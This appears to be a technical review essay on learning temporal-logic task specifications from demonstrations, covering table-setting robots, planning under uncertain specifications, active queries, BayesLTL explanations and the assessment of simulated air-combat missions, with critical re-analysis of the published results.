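Shah and colleagues distinguish surplus orderings from incorrect ones because surplus orderings "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". This holds for a robot that sets the table itself, because if the inferred formula contains every true clause plus some extra ones, any execution that satisfies it also satisfies the true rule. The extra clauses only leave the robot fewer ways to do the job. Adding "fork before spoon" cuts the acceptable orders from 6,720 to 3,360, and a robot that could not find the fork would leave the spoon off the table too.

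When a robot acts on an inferred formula, a missing ordering is more dangerous than a surplus one. In the *PUnS* experiment, the most probable formula lacked an ordering, and the arm that followed it broke the stacking rule in 8 of 20 runs. The similarity score does not reflect this difference. The formula without the centrepiece clause permits a collision, yet it scores 0.92, the same as the formula with one surplus ordering, which never leads to a mistake.

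When the robot judges other people's work, however, a formula with surplus orderings makes it reject correct executions. The forest prior's MAP formula would reject four of the demonstrations it was trained on, all of which the experimenters had accepted as correct. If people chose at random among the acceptable orders, it would reject half of their executions. A robot that had learned one complete order would reject 6,719 of the 6,720 acceptable orders. If the formula is missing orderings, the robot accepts work that it should reject.

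An apprentice's ability to judge how a task is carried out inspired the method, and Shah and colleagues list monitoring executions among the uses of an inferred formula. In their later work on air-combat exercises, where the learner does judge other people's missions, they suggest that the forest prior's longer chains led it to classify successful missions as failures.

### The reviewers' objections

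The three NeurIPS reviewers of Shah and colleagues' paper disagreed about this evidence. One thought the experiments were suitable and detailed enough to reproduce given the data, and praised the combination of Bayesian learning with temporal logic. Another said the paper's main flaw was its "very weak experiments." That reviewer accepted a toy example for explaining the method but found the tasks far too simple to show its value, and asked for a more substantial dataset.

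The remaining reviewer pointed out that the experiments didn't match the paper's opening argument. The method is meant for tasks that people can judge before they can perform them, but anyone can set a table, and a program generated the routes. The reviewer also objected to the single run and asked what would happen if actions sometimes failed or if the teachers were less than expert.

Shah and colleagues could have partly answered the objection about the single run with the data they had. Their training sets were random subsets of the same 71 demonstrations, so all the larger ones drew on the same six people and overlapped heavily. They could have trained the learner on five participants and checked whether the formula accepted the sixth person's table settings, then repeated this for each participant. If five people shared a habit that the sixth did not, the formula would have wrongly rejected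 the sixth person's demonstrations.

The reviewers did not mention that the simplicity of the tasks makes the results easier to check. The dinner table has only twelve true clauses and a short list of published settings, so anyone can work out roughly what the posterior should be and compare it with the output. On a larger and more realistic task, the surplus fork rule would probably have seemed like a reasonable inference.

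## 2019 to 2021: acting on the posterior and questioning the teacher

After watching people lay a table 30 times, a robot has a list of formulas and their probabilities. Following only the most probable formula can lead to mistakes, as it did for the arm that broke the stacking rule in 8 of 20 runs. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, by Ankit Shah, Shen Li and Julie Shah, uses the whole list. In Robohub's *Showing robots how to do your chores*, Ankit Shah describes the robot as "essentially hedging its bets". The method scores each execution against every formula in the posterior and trains the robot to maximize that score.

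### Four ways to satisfy a posterior

An execution either satisfies a single formula or it doesn't, but there is no single way to satisfy 25 formulas with different probabilities. Let s(α, φ) be +1 if the trace α satisfies φ and −1 if it violates φ. Shah, Li and Shah offer four rewards built from these scores:

| Criterion | Reward for the trace α |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(α, φ) for the most probable formula only |
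| Maximum coverage | The sum of s(α, φ) over all formulas, each counting equally |
| Minimum regret | The sum of P(φ) · s(α, φ) over all formulas |
| Chance constrained | The same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas, added in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ |

They recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when a learner has inferred them from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computing time when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

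Written out, with P(φ | D) for the posterior, the minimum-regret reward is

J(α) = Σ P(φ | D) · s(α, φ)

If the formulas that accept α have total probability p, then J(α) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A robot that maximises J therefore seeks the execution most likely to be acceptable. The name fits because 1 − J is the average shortfall from a perfect score.

The criteria disagree most when the formulas conflict. In one of the paper's simulated examples, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 each require visiting a different point and forbid visiting a third. A formula with probability 0.8 requires visiting the third point. Maximum coverage satisfies the two less probable formulas because they outnumber the other one. Minimum regret satisfies the most probable formula and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

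### Progressing formulas into a Markov decision process

Standard planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms work on a Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Ordering rules don't fit this form, because once the plate and the bowl are both on the table, their positions don't show which was placed first.

Progression supplies the missing memory. After each step, the planner replaces a formula with whatever still has to hold from the next step on:

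- *G p* stays as it is while p is true, and becomes false as soon as p is false.
- *F p* stays as it is until p becomes true, and then drops out.
- *p U q* drops out when q becomes true. Until then it stays as it is while p is true, and becomes false if p fails.

The paper's worked example has two formulas. Shah and colleagues give a table-setting version of it in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*:

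- φ₁ = *G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate)*, with probability 0.3
- φ₂ = *G ¬fork ∧ F bowl*, with probability 0.7

Both formulas require the bowl and forbid the fork, and φ₁ also requires the plate to be placed before the bowl. If the robot places the plate, the "until" clause of φ₁ drops out, and both formulas are now *G ¬fork ∧ F bowl*. If it then places the bowl, both reduce to *G ¬fork*. The robot has nothing left to do, so it can stop, and both formulas count as satisfied. If it instead places the bowl first, φ₁ becomes false while φ₂ reduces to *G ¬fork*.

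| What the robot has done | Left of φ₁ | Left of φ₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | φ₁ | φ₂ | 0 |
| Plate | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | 0 |
| Plate, then bowl | G ¬fork | G ¬fork | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Bowl without the plate | False | G ¬fork | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork, before finishing | False | False | −1 |

Each row is a state of the new decision process. φ₁ has four states and φ₂ has three, but only these five of the twelve pairs can occur. For example, no execution satisfies φ₁ and violates φ₂. The planner finds the reachable pairs by starting from the original formulas and following every possible step. It then combines them with the physical states of the task, so each state includes both where things are and what the rules still require.

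For the dinner table, the posterior's 25 formulas gave 3,025 such states. Each of the eight pieces is either placed or not, which makes 256 arrangements, so the full problem had 774,400 states. Shah, Li and Shah solved it with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action in each state leads to. They used a shortcut from earlier work on reward machines. Because progression is predictable, the learner can work out the result of one physical move in all 3,025 formula states and update them together. The robot learned faster this way, and its results varied less between training runs.

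### Why the stricter rule wins

In the example, placing the plate and then the bowl earns 1, while placing only the bowl earns 0.4. The robot therefore follows φ₁, although φ₂ is more than twice as probable. Every execution that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂, so following the stricter rule earns credit for both. (The table-setting version in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* states this implication backwards.)

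Making the stricter rule, φ₁, less likely doesn't change the learner's choice unless extra work is penalized. If its probability were 0.01 instead of 0.3, plate then bowl would still earn 1 and the bowl alone 0.98. If the learner discounts rewards by 5% for each step of delay, as in one of the paper's small examples, it leaves out the plate when the probability of φ₁ is below 0.025.

This caution makes sense when a mistake matters much more than an unnecessary plate. But Bayesian specification inference tends to produce ordering constraints that the task doesn't require, and the minimum-regret robot follows nearly all of them. Shah, Li and Shah measured the effect by simulating 20,000 table settings for each criterion, in a task with 6,720 acceptable placement orders.

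| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

A robot choosing evenly among all the acceptable orders would have used about 6,400 of them in 20,000 runs. The minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third as many. Much of the loss came from the 21 least probable formulas, which together held at most a tenth of the probability. Including them cut the number of orders by more than half and prevented only two violations in 20,000 runs. For this posterior, the chance-constrained criterion seems the better choice.

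In the run with three formulas, the true rule was the fourth most probable, so the robot planned without it and still broke it only 13 times. Together, the three formulas it used must have contained the stacking orders, although the most probable one lacked some. A posterior can therefore guide a robot well even when its most probable formulas are all wrong, provided their errors differ.

On the real arm, minimum regret and both chance-constrained settings produced no violations in 20 runs each, and every run used a different order. When the robot could not see an object, it placed the others and then waited for the hidden one to reappear.

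### Asking about the doubtful execution

The robot cannot learn from planning whether the plate is necessary, and it will never find out if it always places the plate first. In 2020 Ankit Shah, Samir Wadhwania and Julie Shah proposed that the robot should sometimes perform the execution it is least sure about and ask the teacher whether it was acceptable. Machine-learning researchers call this uncertainty sampling.

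The minimum-regret reward is J = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that an execution is acceptable, so the robot is least certain when J is closest to zero. It therefore picks the final state of the decision process with the smallest absolute reward. In the example, the final states have rewards of 1, 0.4 and −1, so the robot picks the one with 0.4 and places the bowl without the plate. To plan this query, it gives the chosen final state a reward of 1, the states on the way to it 0, and everything else −1.

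If the teacher always answers correctly, this is also the most informative question the robot can ask. The answer then depends only on which formula is true, so a query that splits the probability in half yields one bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can yield.

However, the robot has to perform the behaviour it is asking about, so it must touch the centrepiece to ask whether the centrepiece is off limits. About half of all ideal queries will turn out to be unacceptable behaviour, which is harmless when the robot is handling a bowl but could be expensive in a factory.

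### What a rejection is worth

The 2018 likelihoods covered only acceptable demonstrations, so Shah and colleagues added a rule for rejected executions. Of a formula's 2^N truth patterns, 2^N − 1 violate it. Spreading the probability of a rejected execution evenly over those patterns gives a weight of 2^N/(2^N − 1). For a rejected trace α that violates φ₁, the ratio between two formulas is

- [2^N₁ / (2^N₁ − 1)] ÷ [2^N₂ / (2^N₂ − 1)], if α also violates φ₂
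- [2^N₁ / (2^N₁ − 1)] ÷ ε, if α satisfies φ₂

The published versions contain several misprints. In the 2020 paper, the equation for rejected executions labels them 1 (acceptable) instead of 0, and the accompanying text lists 2^N clauses in the formula instead of N. The journal article by Shah and colleagues repeats the error in the number of clauses and also counts 2^N violating patterns instead of 2^N − 1, although its equation is correct.

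| Clauses in the formula | Weight when it correctly accepts | Weight when it correctly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.004 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.0002 |

A correct rejection gives a long formula almost no support, and the journal article notes that the rule then nearly matches the complexity-independent likelihood. Rejections mainly rule out formulas that would have accepted the execution, including the empty formula, which a single rejection eliminates.

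Either answer from the teacher is enough to choose between the strict and loose formulas. If the task allows at most four clauses and ε is a log penalty, a formula that gets the label wrong has a weight of 1/65,536. If the teacher rejects the bowl without the plate, the strict formula scores 0.3 × 8/7, or about 0.34, and the loose one 0.7/65,536, or about 0.00001. If the teacher accepts it, the loose formula scores 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and the strict one about 0.000005.

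Rejections also give evidence of how the program applied ε. If ε were a plain factor, the 2018 setting would make it about 42 for a task with five pieces and no "always" conditions. A formula that wrongly accepted a rejected execution would get a factor of 42, while one that correctly rejected it would get at most 2, so every rejection would favour the wrong formulas. Robots that learned this way could hardly have benefited from queries. Unless the 2020 code used a different setting, it must have applied ε as a log penalty.

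Under the log penalty, a wrong label lowers the true rule's score as much as a faulty demonstration does. With five pieces, the score falls to at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of its previous value. Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's assessments are perfect.

The paper gives accepted queries the same weight as demonstrations, 2^N for every formula they satisfy. This causes a less visible problem, because the weight is meant for actions chosen by someone following the rule, and the robot chooses its queries without knowing the rule. If the robot wants to ask about the bowl and happens to put the fork down before the knife, the teacher's acceptance doubles the odds of "fork before knife", although the teacher did not choose that order. After three such queries the odds are eight times higher. The complexity-independent likelihood avoids this because all the formulas that predicted the label correctly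 keep their relative probabilities. A learner could use it for queries and keep the complexity-based likelihood for demonstrations.

### Simulated teachers

Shah and colleagues tested the queries on the 2018 map task, with up to five points to visit and five threats. For each run they drew a true formula from the prior and generated two demonstrations that satisfied it. Three learners started from these demonstrations. An active learner asked about the execution it was least sure of, a random learner acted at random and asked about the result, and a third received only more demonstrations. All three saw the same total number of executions. There were 200 runs for each number of queries from one to six.

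The active learner had the highest median similarity score, and its lead grew with the number of executions. The demonstration-only learner was about as confident, judging by the entropy of its posterior (a measure of how widely the probability is spread), but its similarity was lower because the posterior was often centred on the wrong rule. The random learner stayed uncertain for longer.

Shah and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, had already found the same pattern in 200 preliminary trials. The trials included a fourth learner that built its queries by altering only the most probable formula. This learner ended up less certain than the active learner, which suggests that the rest of the posterior helps in choosing queries.

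Shah and colleagues suggest that the false confidence may come from repeated demonstrations, as when a habit passes for a rule in the fork-and-spoon example. If the simulated teacher varied its routes at random, repetition can explain only part of that confidence. Two points allowed in either order would then appear in the same order in all eight demonstrations about once in 128 cases, and almost never in all of 50. Yet Shah reports in *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices* that the active approach found the true rule with near certainty from eight executions, while learning from demonstrations alone struggled to match it with as many as 50.

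A more likely cause is that the teacher always avoided threats it could safely have entered. The prior leaves each threat out of the true rule with probability 0.2, so on average one threat in five is safe to enter. If the simulated teacher had no reason to go there, every demonstration would be consistent with a rule against it. The odds in favor of that false rule start at 4 to 1 and double with each demonstration, reaching 1,024 to 1 after eight. The active learner could choose threats as destinations, so it could enter one and ask the teacher about it. The paper does not describe how the teacher's routes treated threats outside the rule, and a sampler that had not converged could also have produced a confident wrong answer.

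### Twenty-seven people teach a robot

In the user study, people taught a robot arm to move five pieces from one table to another. Each participant gave two demonstrations and answered three queries, then watched the robot set the table three times. Eighteen people took part in person, but hardware failures ended three sessions. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and twelve more people gave demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely. Excluding the three failed sessions, the study had 27 participants.

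Task 1 required all five pieces, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl stacked in that order and the fork and knife placed at any time. Task 2 required the dinner plate and then the bowl, made the fork and knife optional, and prohibited the small plate.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Median similarity | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| True rule ranked first | 14 | 2 | 16 |
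| Top formula one clause off | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Incorrect table settings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot made no mistakes in 81 test runs, which luck cannot explain, because a random order of the five pieces in Task 1 is acceptable only one time in six. But the robot could have done this without learning any rule if it had copied the participant's first demonstration every time. Planning with minimum regret also lets the robot avoid mistakes without having learned exactly the right rule, since extra clauses in a formula never lead to a mistake. The formulas are better evidence of what the robot had learned, and the top one was wrong for 11 of the 27 people.

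Task 2 was probably harder because the method's prior favors required pieces. The prior odds that the optional fork is compulsory are 4 to 1, and if both demonstrations happen to include it, each doubles the odds, bringing them to 16 to 1. The robot then has three questions to resolve its uncertainty about the fork, the knife and any accidental orderings. With only six participants, the 95% confidence interval for the median similarity is 0.59 to 0.99, so the size of the difference between the tasks is very uncertain.

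### When demonstrations beat questions

The introduction to *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* gives an average similarity of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92. These figures appear to come from the fifteen in-person participants alone, because an earlier version of the paper by Shah and colleagues reports the same average and interval for that group.

The earlier version also contains a comparison that the later one leaves out. Each of the fifteen participants taught the robot Task 1 in three ways, in varying order: with two demonstrations and three active queries, two demonstrations and three random queries, or five demonstrations and no queries. Active queries beat random ones, as in the simulation, but five demonstrations did better than both. Their average similarity was 0.93, against 0.86 for active queries, a statistically significant difference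 (p < 0.01). The participants noticed little difference, rating the robot's learning at 9.0 out of 10 with active queries, 8.6 with random ones and 9.1 with demonstrations alone.

Their comments suggest why demonstrations worked so well. One participant described showing the robot five different orders so that it would see which parts of the order mattered. Two good demonstrations can be enough for this, whereas the answer to a query gives at most one bit of information. In Task 1, seven of the ten pairs of pieces can go in either order. If someone first places the fork, knife, dinner plate, small plate and bowl, and then the dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife and fork, the second demonstration reverses all seven pairs and rules out every false ordering. A teacher who picks acceptable orders at random would leave about four false orderings after two demonstrations and about one after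 five.

Shah and colleagues reran the simulation with the Task 1 rule and found that demonstrations should do at least as well as queries. Every piece in that task is compulsory, so the main risk is inferring false orderings, which varied demonstrations remove. Queries should help more when a rule leaves some pieces optional or some places open, as Task 2 does, but the comparison did not include Task 2.

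In his 2021 thesis, Shah let the robot decide each time whether to request another demonstration or an assessment of its own attempt. He also varied how carefully the simulated teacher chose its demonstrations. When the robot could choose what to request, it converged on the true rule even if the teacher's demonstrations were correct but not chosen to be informative.

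## 2019 to 2023: explaining plans and judging air-combat exercises

A learner given both acceptable and unacceptable executions can look for a rule that separates them. Joseph Kim and colleagues used such rules to explain how two sets of plans differ. Shah's group, working with the defence company Lockheed Martin, used them to assess simulated air-combat missions and compared the results with an expert's judgments.

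### A formula that separates two sets of plans

*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) presented a sampler called BayesLTL. It takes two sets of traces, A and B, and looks for formulas that the traces in A satisfy and the traces in B violate. If the plate is laid before the bowl in every trace in A and in none in B, "plate before bowl" explains how the two sets differ. A formula's accuracy is the share of all traces that it assigns to the correct set.

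Each formula joins clauses from one of seven templates:

| Template | Table-setting example | LTL form |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The hands are always clear of the centrepiece | G p |
| Eventuality | The fork gets to its place | F p |
| At most once | Nobody puts the fork back after removing it | G(p → (p W G ¬p)) |
| Stability | The fork gets to its place and stays there | FG p ∧ G(p → (p W G ¬p)) |
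| Until | The lid stays on until the guests sit down | p U q |
| Response | Whenever a glass tips over, someone later rights it | G(p → X F q) |
| Precedence | No bowl without a plate before it | (q ∧ ¬p) R ¬p |

The operator R ("release") in the last row requires its right-hand side to hold up to and including the step where its left-hand side becomes true, or to the end if that never happens.

BayesLTL can express the stability and response rules that the 2018 template leaves out. However, it cannot mix templates in one formula, so it could find only parts of the dinner-table rule.

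Twenty propositions can fill a template's two blanks in 400 ways, and any subset of the resulting clauses makes a formula, so there are still 2⁴⁰⁰ candidate formulas.

The prior has three factors: a weight for the template, a penalty for the number of clauses, and the average weight of the propositions used. Users can raise the weights of templates or propositions they consider more informative. In the tests, Kim and colleagues set these weights equal, so the prior favoured formulas with fewer clauses.

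### A likelihood that does not count clauses

A trace in A has likelihood 1 − α if it satisfies the formula and α otherwise, while a trace in B has likelihood 1 − β if it violates the formula and β otherwise. Kim and colleagues set both α and β to 0.01, so each misclassified trace divides a formula's score by 99. If two formulas misclassify the same number of traces, the one with the higher prior scores higher.

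This is the complexity-independent likelihood from 2018 with a second set of traces, B, added. The traces in B count against the empty formula, so the learner no longer has to reward extra clauses.

The two scoring rules treat a superfluous clause in opposite ways. Suppose a clause holds in all 20 traces in A, and adding it to a formula changes no classification. The complexity-based likelihood doubles the formula's score once for each trace, which multiplies it by about a million in total. The likelihood for rejected executions hardly reduces this increase, except for very short formulas. Under BayesLTL, the clause leaves the likelihood unchanged and lowers the prior.

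BayesLTL also penalizes a misclassified trace much less. If ε is read as a log penalty, a single violation divides the score of a dinner-table formula by 2¹⁴⁸. In BayesLTL, the factor is 99 for tasks of any size.

### Adding and removing clauses

BayesLTL uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling with a custom proposal distribution. Four times in five, it proposes a small change to the current formula, either adding a random clause from the same template or removing one. Otherwise, it proposes a new formula drawn from the prior, which is the only way it can change templates. Each run takes 2,000 samples and discards the first 300.

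These proposals suit the problem better than redrawing one random choice in a program, because a single step can always add or remove any one clause. They may be less suited to finding the right template, because a fresh draw is compared with a formula the sampler has already improved and is unlikely to produce a good formula with several clauses.

### Results on planning problems

Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on six domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, routing aircraft and scheduling satellites. For each domain they used three problems of increasing size, with 11 to 55 propositions, and drew 20 true formulas at random for each problem. For each formula, a planner produced 20 plans that satisfied it and 20 that violated it.

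BayesLTL's average accuracy on the 18 problems ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, and each run took less than five seconds. Its output almost always included the true formula. Kim and colleagues also ran a miner by Neider and Gavran, which turns the search into a Boolean satisfiability problem and returns one shortest formula. The miner timed out on 202 of the 360 cases with a five-minute limit. BayesLTL had an advantage because the true formulas came from its own seven templates, while the miner had to search all of LTL.

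High accuracy was also fairly easy to reach. Scoring 2,000 random formulas and keeping the best gave average accuracies between 0.83 and 0.99. Many different formulas can separate 20 plans from 20 others, and in the largest shopping problem BayesLTL returned an average of 114.5 explanations per case. Kim and colleagues present this variety as an advantage but leave choosing a small, sufficient set to future work. They did not test whether the formulas helped people understand the plans.

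*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that BayesLTL does not address where the two sets of plans come from or how to answer a specific question, such as why a plan includes one action instead of another. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) addresses a different problem, explaining why a single trace satisfies or violates a known formula.

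### Wrong labels

To test BayesLTL with faulty data, Kim and colleagues swapped some traces between the two sets and checked the resulting formulas against the original labels. Average accuracy stayed above 0.9 with a quarter of the traces swapped. It fell sharply when more than 40% were swapped, as one would expect, since at 50% the labels carry no information. Neider and Gavran's miner, which requires a perfect fit, never found a formula when 10% or more of the traces were swapped.

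The result shows why a mild, fixed penalty is useful. With 10 of 40 labels wrong, the true formula still matches the other 30, and it ranks first unless another formula fits the faulty labels better. The posterior probabilities are less trustworthy, because α = 0.01 implies that about 1% of labels are wrong, not 25%.

Later methods removed the need for templates. The method in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) searches for the smallest formula of any shape that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction of the traces. Scarlet, the tool presented in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), was faster on 256 synthetic samples with misclassification thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%. However, according to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas of size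 greater than 15.

All these methods assume that the traces are accurate. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) also allows for up to k wrong truth values within each trace, for example when a sensor misses the fork.

### Twenty-four air-combat missions

Large-force exercises train combat pilots in missions with dozens of aircraft. Afterwards, a mission commander reviews the recordings and decides which objectives the pilots achieved. Craven, Oden and colleagues wanted software to suggest these decisions. Their 2019 paper, *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions*, reported the first results from the study that Shah and colleagues later included in their 2021 preprint and 2023 article.

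Each simulated mission had 18 friendly aircraft: eight escorts, eight that attacked air defences, and two strike aircraft that had to bomb a target within a time window. With advice from an experienced mission commander, the team wrote 12 scripts, including a flawless mission, a late strike and a strike on the wrong target. They intended to run each script twice, but because of a mix-up, one ran three times and another once. An F-22 pilot who had commanded large training exercises then judged all 24 missions.

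Three objectives remained in the journal version:

- gain and maintain air superiority
- destroy the assigned target within the time window
- lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft

A fourth objective, suppressing enemy air defences, dropped out because the team could not extract accurate propositions for it from the simulator.

Experts helped reduce each battle to 11 propositions, which the learner received as input. Five were candidates for "always" clauses: friendly losses below 25%, 50% and 75%, and the strike aircraft not being fired upon or shot down. Six were candidates for "eventually" clauses: enemy losses of 50%, 75% and 100%, the release of the last weapon, the strike aircraft reaching their on-target phase, and a hit on the assigned target.

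The learner judged a new mission by adding up the posterior probabilities of the formulas that accepted it, and predicted "achieved" if the total was at least 0.5.

### Agreement with the expert

Shah and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the missions into four groups of six and tested on each group in turn after training on the other three. They compared the Bayesian learner with recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and with a transformer, which can relate any two steps directly.

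They report F1 scores. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of missions given the label that should have it) and recall (the fraction of missions that should have the label that were given it). The figures below average the scores for "achieved" and "failed", weighted by how common each label is.

| Classifier | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, sets of chains | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
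| Bayesian, forests | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Recurrent networks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The recurrent networks learned nothing useful and labeled every mission "achieved", the most common label. The expert gave that label to 16 of the 24 missions for each of the first two objectives and to 15 for the third, so always answering "achieved" scores 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48.

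The Bayesian learner's lead is smaller when measured by plain accuracy, which Craven and colleagues also report. It judged 16, 17 and 21 missions correctly, against 16, 16 and 15 for the networks. On air superiority, it was right no more often than a program that always answered "achieved", although it caught some of the failures. The clear improvement was on losses, where one of the propositions, friendly losses below 25%, is nearly the same as the objective.

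In their 2021 preprint, Shah and colleagues compared their Bayesian learner only with recurrent networks, and concluded that it matched the expert better than supervised learning techniques did. For the journal version they added a transformer, which beat the Bayesian learner on two of the three objectives. They accordingly call the agreement with the expert "equivalent" in the discussion, but in the conclusion they still repeat the preprint's claim, which the new results do not support.

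Twenty-four missions are too few to be sure that the transformer and the Bayesian learner are even "equivalent". The transformer leads by about one mission on the target and about four or five on air superiority, while the Bayesian learner leads by about one on losses. The two Bayesian priors also differ by about one mission on the target, which is too little to support Shah and colleagues' explanation that forests favour longer chains.

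The missions were not fully independent either. If one run of a script was in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier could do well by recognising the script. Keeping both runs in the same set would have prevented this. The pilot also watched the runs of each script one after the other, which may have made his verdicts on them more alike. Only one expert judged the missions, so there is no way to tell how closely two commanders would have agreed.

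### Training on successes alone

Shah and colleagues then trained the Bayesian learner and the transformer on 80% of the successful missions for each objective and none of the failures. They tested both on the remaining successes and all the failures. The transformer accepted every mission. The Bayesian learner, with the sets-of-chains prior, rejected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures for the three objectives.

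Its F1 score on air superiority was nevertheless lower than the transformer's, at 0.44 against 0.50. The article describes these scores as weighted averages over both labels, but they are consistent only with F1 for the "achieved" label. With four successes and eight failures, labeling all twelve "achieved" gives an F1 of 0.50 for that label and a weighted average of 0.17.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out the number of missions behind them:

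| Objective | Failures rejected | Successes accepted | F1 for "achieved" | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 5 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Target | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Losses | 6 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The printed rejection rate of 63% for losses cannot be right if there were nine failures. The F1 score implies that six of the nine were rejected, or 67%.

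The Bayesian learner has a much better weighted score on all three objectives. But on air superiority it rejected five of eight failures and two of four successes, so it hardly distinguished between them. The results for the other two objectives, the target and losses, are better evidence that it learned something from successes alone.

The transformer was also a weak baseline in this test, because an ordinary classifier trained on only one label can get a perfect training score by always giving that label. A method designed to learn from one kind of example, such as an anomaly detector, would have been a fairer comparison, as would a simple program that kept every clause true in all the successful missions.

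### What the formulas required

Shah and colleagues also trained the Bayesian learner on all 24 missions and examined the most probable formula for each objective. These formulas had F1 scores of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96, measured on those same missions. On air superiority, the fitted formula gave 23 correct verdicts, compared with 16 in cross-validation. The abstract of the 2019 paper gives an accuracy of "0.92 to 0.96" but does not mention that the figures for the objectives come from the training data.

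| Requirement | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly losses always stay below | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Strike aircraft are never shot down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strike aircraft are never fired upon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enemy losses eventually reach | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Strike aircraft reach the on-target phase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strike aircraft release their weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
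| Someone hits the assigned target | No | Yes | No |
| Ordering | Half the enemy aircraft shot down before weapons release | All enemy aircraft shot down before the time window closes | None |

The air-superiority formula is the most reasonable overall. Air superiority should let the strike aircraft work unharmed, and shooting down half the enemy before they release their weapons is a sensible condition. But the limit on friendly losses belongs to another objective, and a mission could achieve air superiority without releasing a weapon.

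The formula correctly requires a hit on the target. It also requires every enemy aircraft to be destroyed, which Shah and colleagues call unnecessary. The objective includes hitting the target within the time window, but none of the reported clauses requires this, so a late strike could satisfy the formula.

The formula for losses includes the objective, which is to keep friendly losses below 25%, but adds five other requirements. A force that lost both strike aircraft could still meet the objective, because they are only 2 of its 18 planes, or 11%. The objective also doesn't require releasing weapons, so a mission that turned back early without losses would meet it, but the formula would reject that mission.

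The complexity-based likelihood explains these additions. A clause that holds in all 15 missions with acceptable losses doubles the formula's score 15 times, a factor of 32,768, and the prior multiplies this by another 4 for an "eventually" clause. The nine failures barely affect the total. Adding a clause can only make a formula stricter, so it never makes the formula accept a failure it previously rejected. Anything that happened in every success therefore tends to enter the formula, even if it doesn't help separate successes from failures.

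The choice of scripts made this worse. None of the 12 describes a mission that turns back early with few losses, so the learner probably had no example of low losses without a weapons release. Adding one such mission, labelled as a success, would probably have removed the clause.

BayesLTL found much shorter explanations when Kim and colleagues applied it to 24 missions from the same simulator, 16 of them successful. In less than a second, it returned ten formulas for air superiority that each classified 23 of the missions correctly, matching the training accuracy of the longer formula in the table. One formula had two clauses, requiring that friendly losses always stay below 25% and that nobody ever shoot at the strike aircraft. Another required losses to stay below 25% only until the strike aircraft released their weapons. These two formulas give different results for a mission that suffers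 heavy losses on the way home, and 24 missions were too few to choose between them.

The expert found BayesLTL's explanations consistent with his view of air superiority, but his full rule needed clauses from several templates, which BayesLTL cannot combine. Short formulas can also omit a real requirement that isn't needed to explain any failed mission. A learner could avoid both problems by combining the 2018 template with BayesLTL's likelihood and then asking the expert about any clause the labels don't settle.

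Craven and colleagues suggest that users delete needless clauses, since each one is visible in the formula. For example, a commander could strike out the weapons release from an objective about losses. The published studies do not report how well the edited formulas would have matched the expert.

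## 2020 to 2026: separating intended rules from habits and recording errors

A pattern that holds in every demonstration, like the weapons release in the successful air-combat missions, may be a rule, a habit or a coincidence. When a demonstration breaks a pattern, the pattern may be optional, the person may have made a mistake, or a sensor reading may be wrong. Later researchers looked for additional evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

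### Arranging the scene to test an order

People tend to repeat themselves when the scene stays the same, so Sobti and colleagues change it before each demonstration. At a dinner table, that would mean moving the spoon closer to hand than the fork. The researchers assume that people take nearly the shortest route the rule allows. They keep the 2018 template, the forest prior and the complexity-based likelihood. In their test task, a person uses the keyboard to steer a dot around a screen, visiting four coloured diamonds and avoiding two maroon rectangles.

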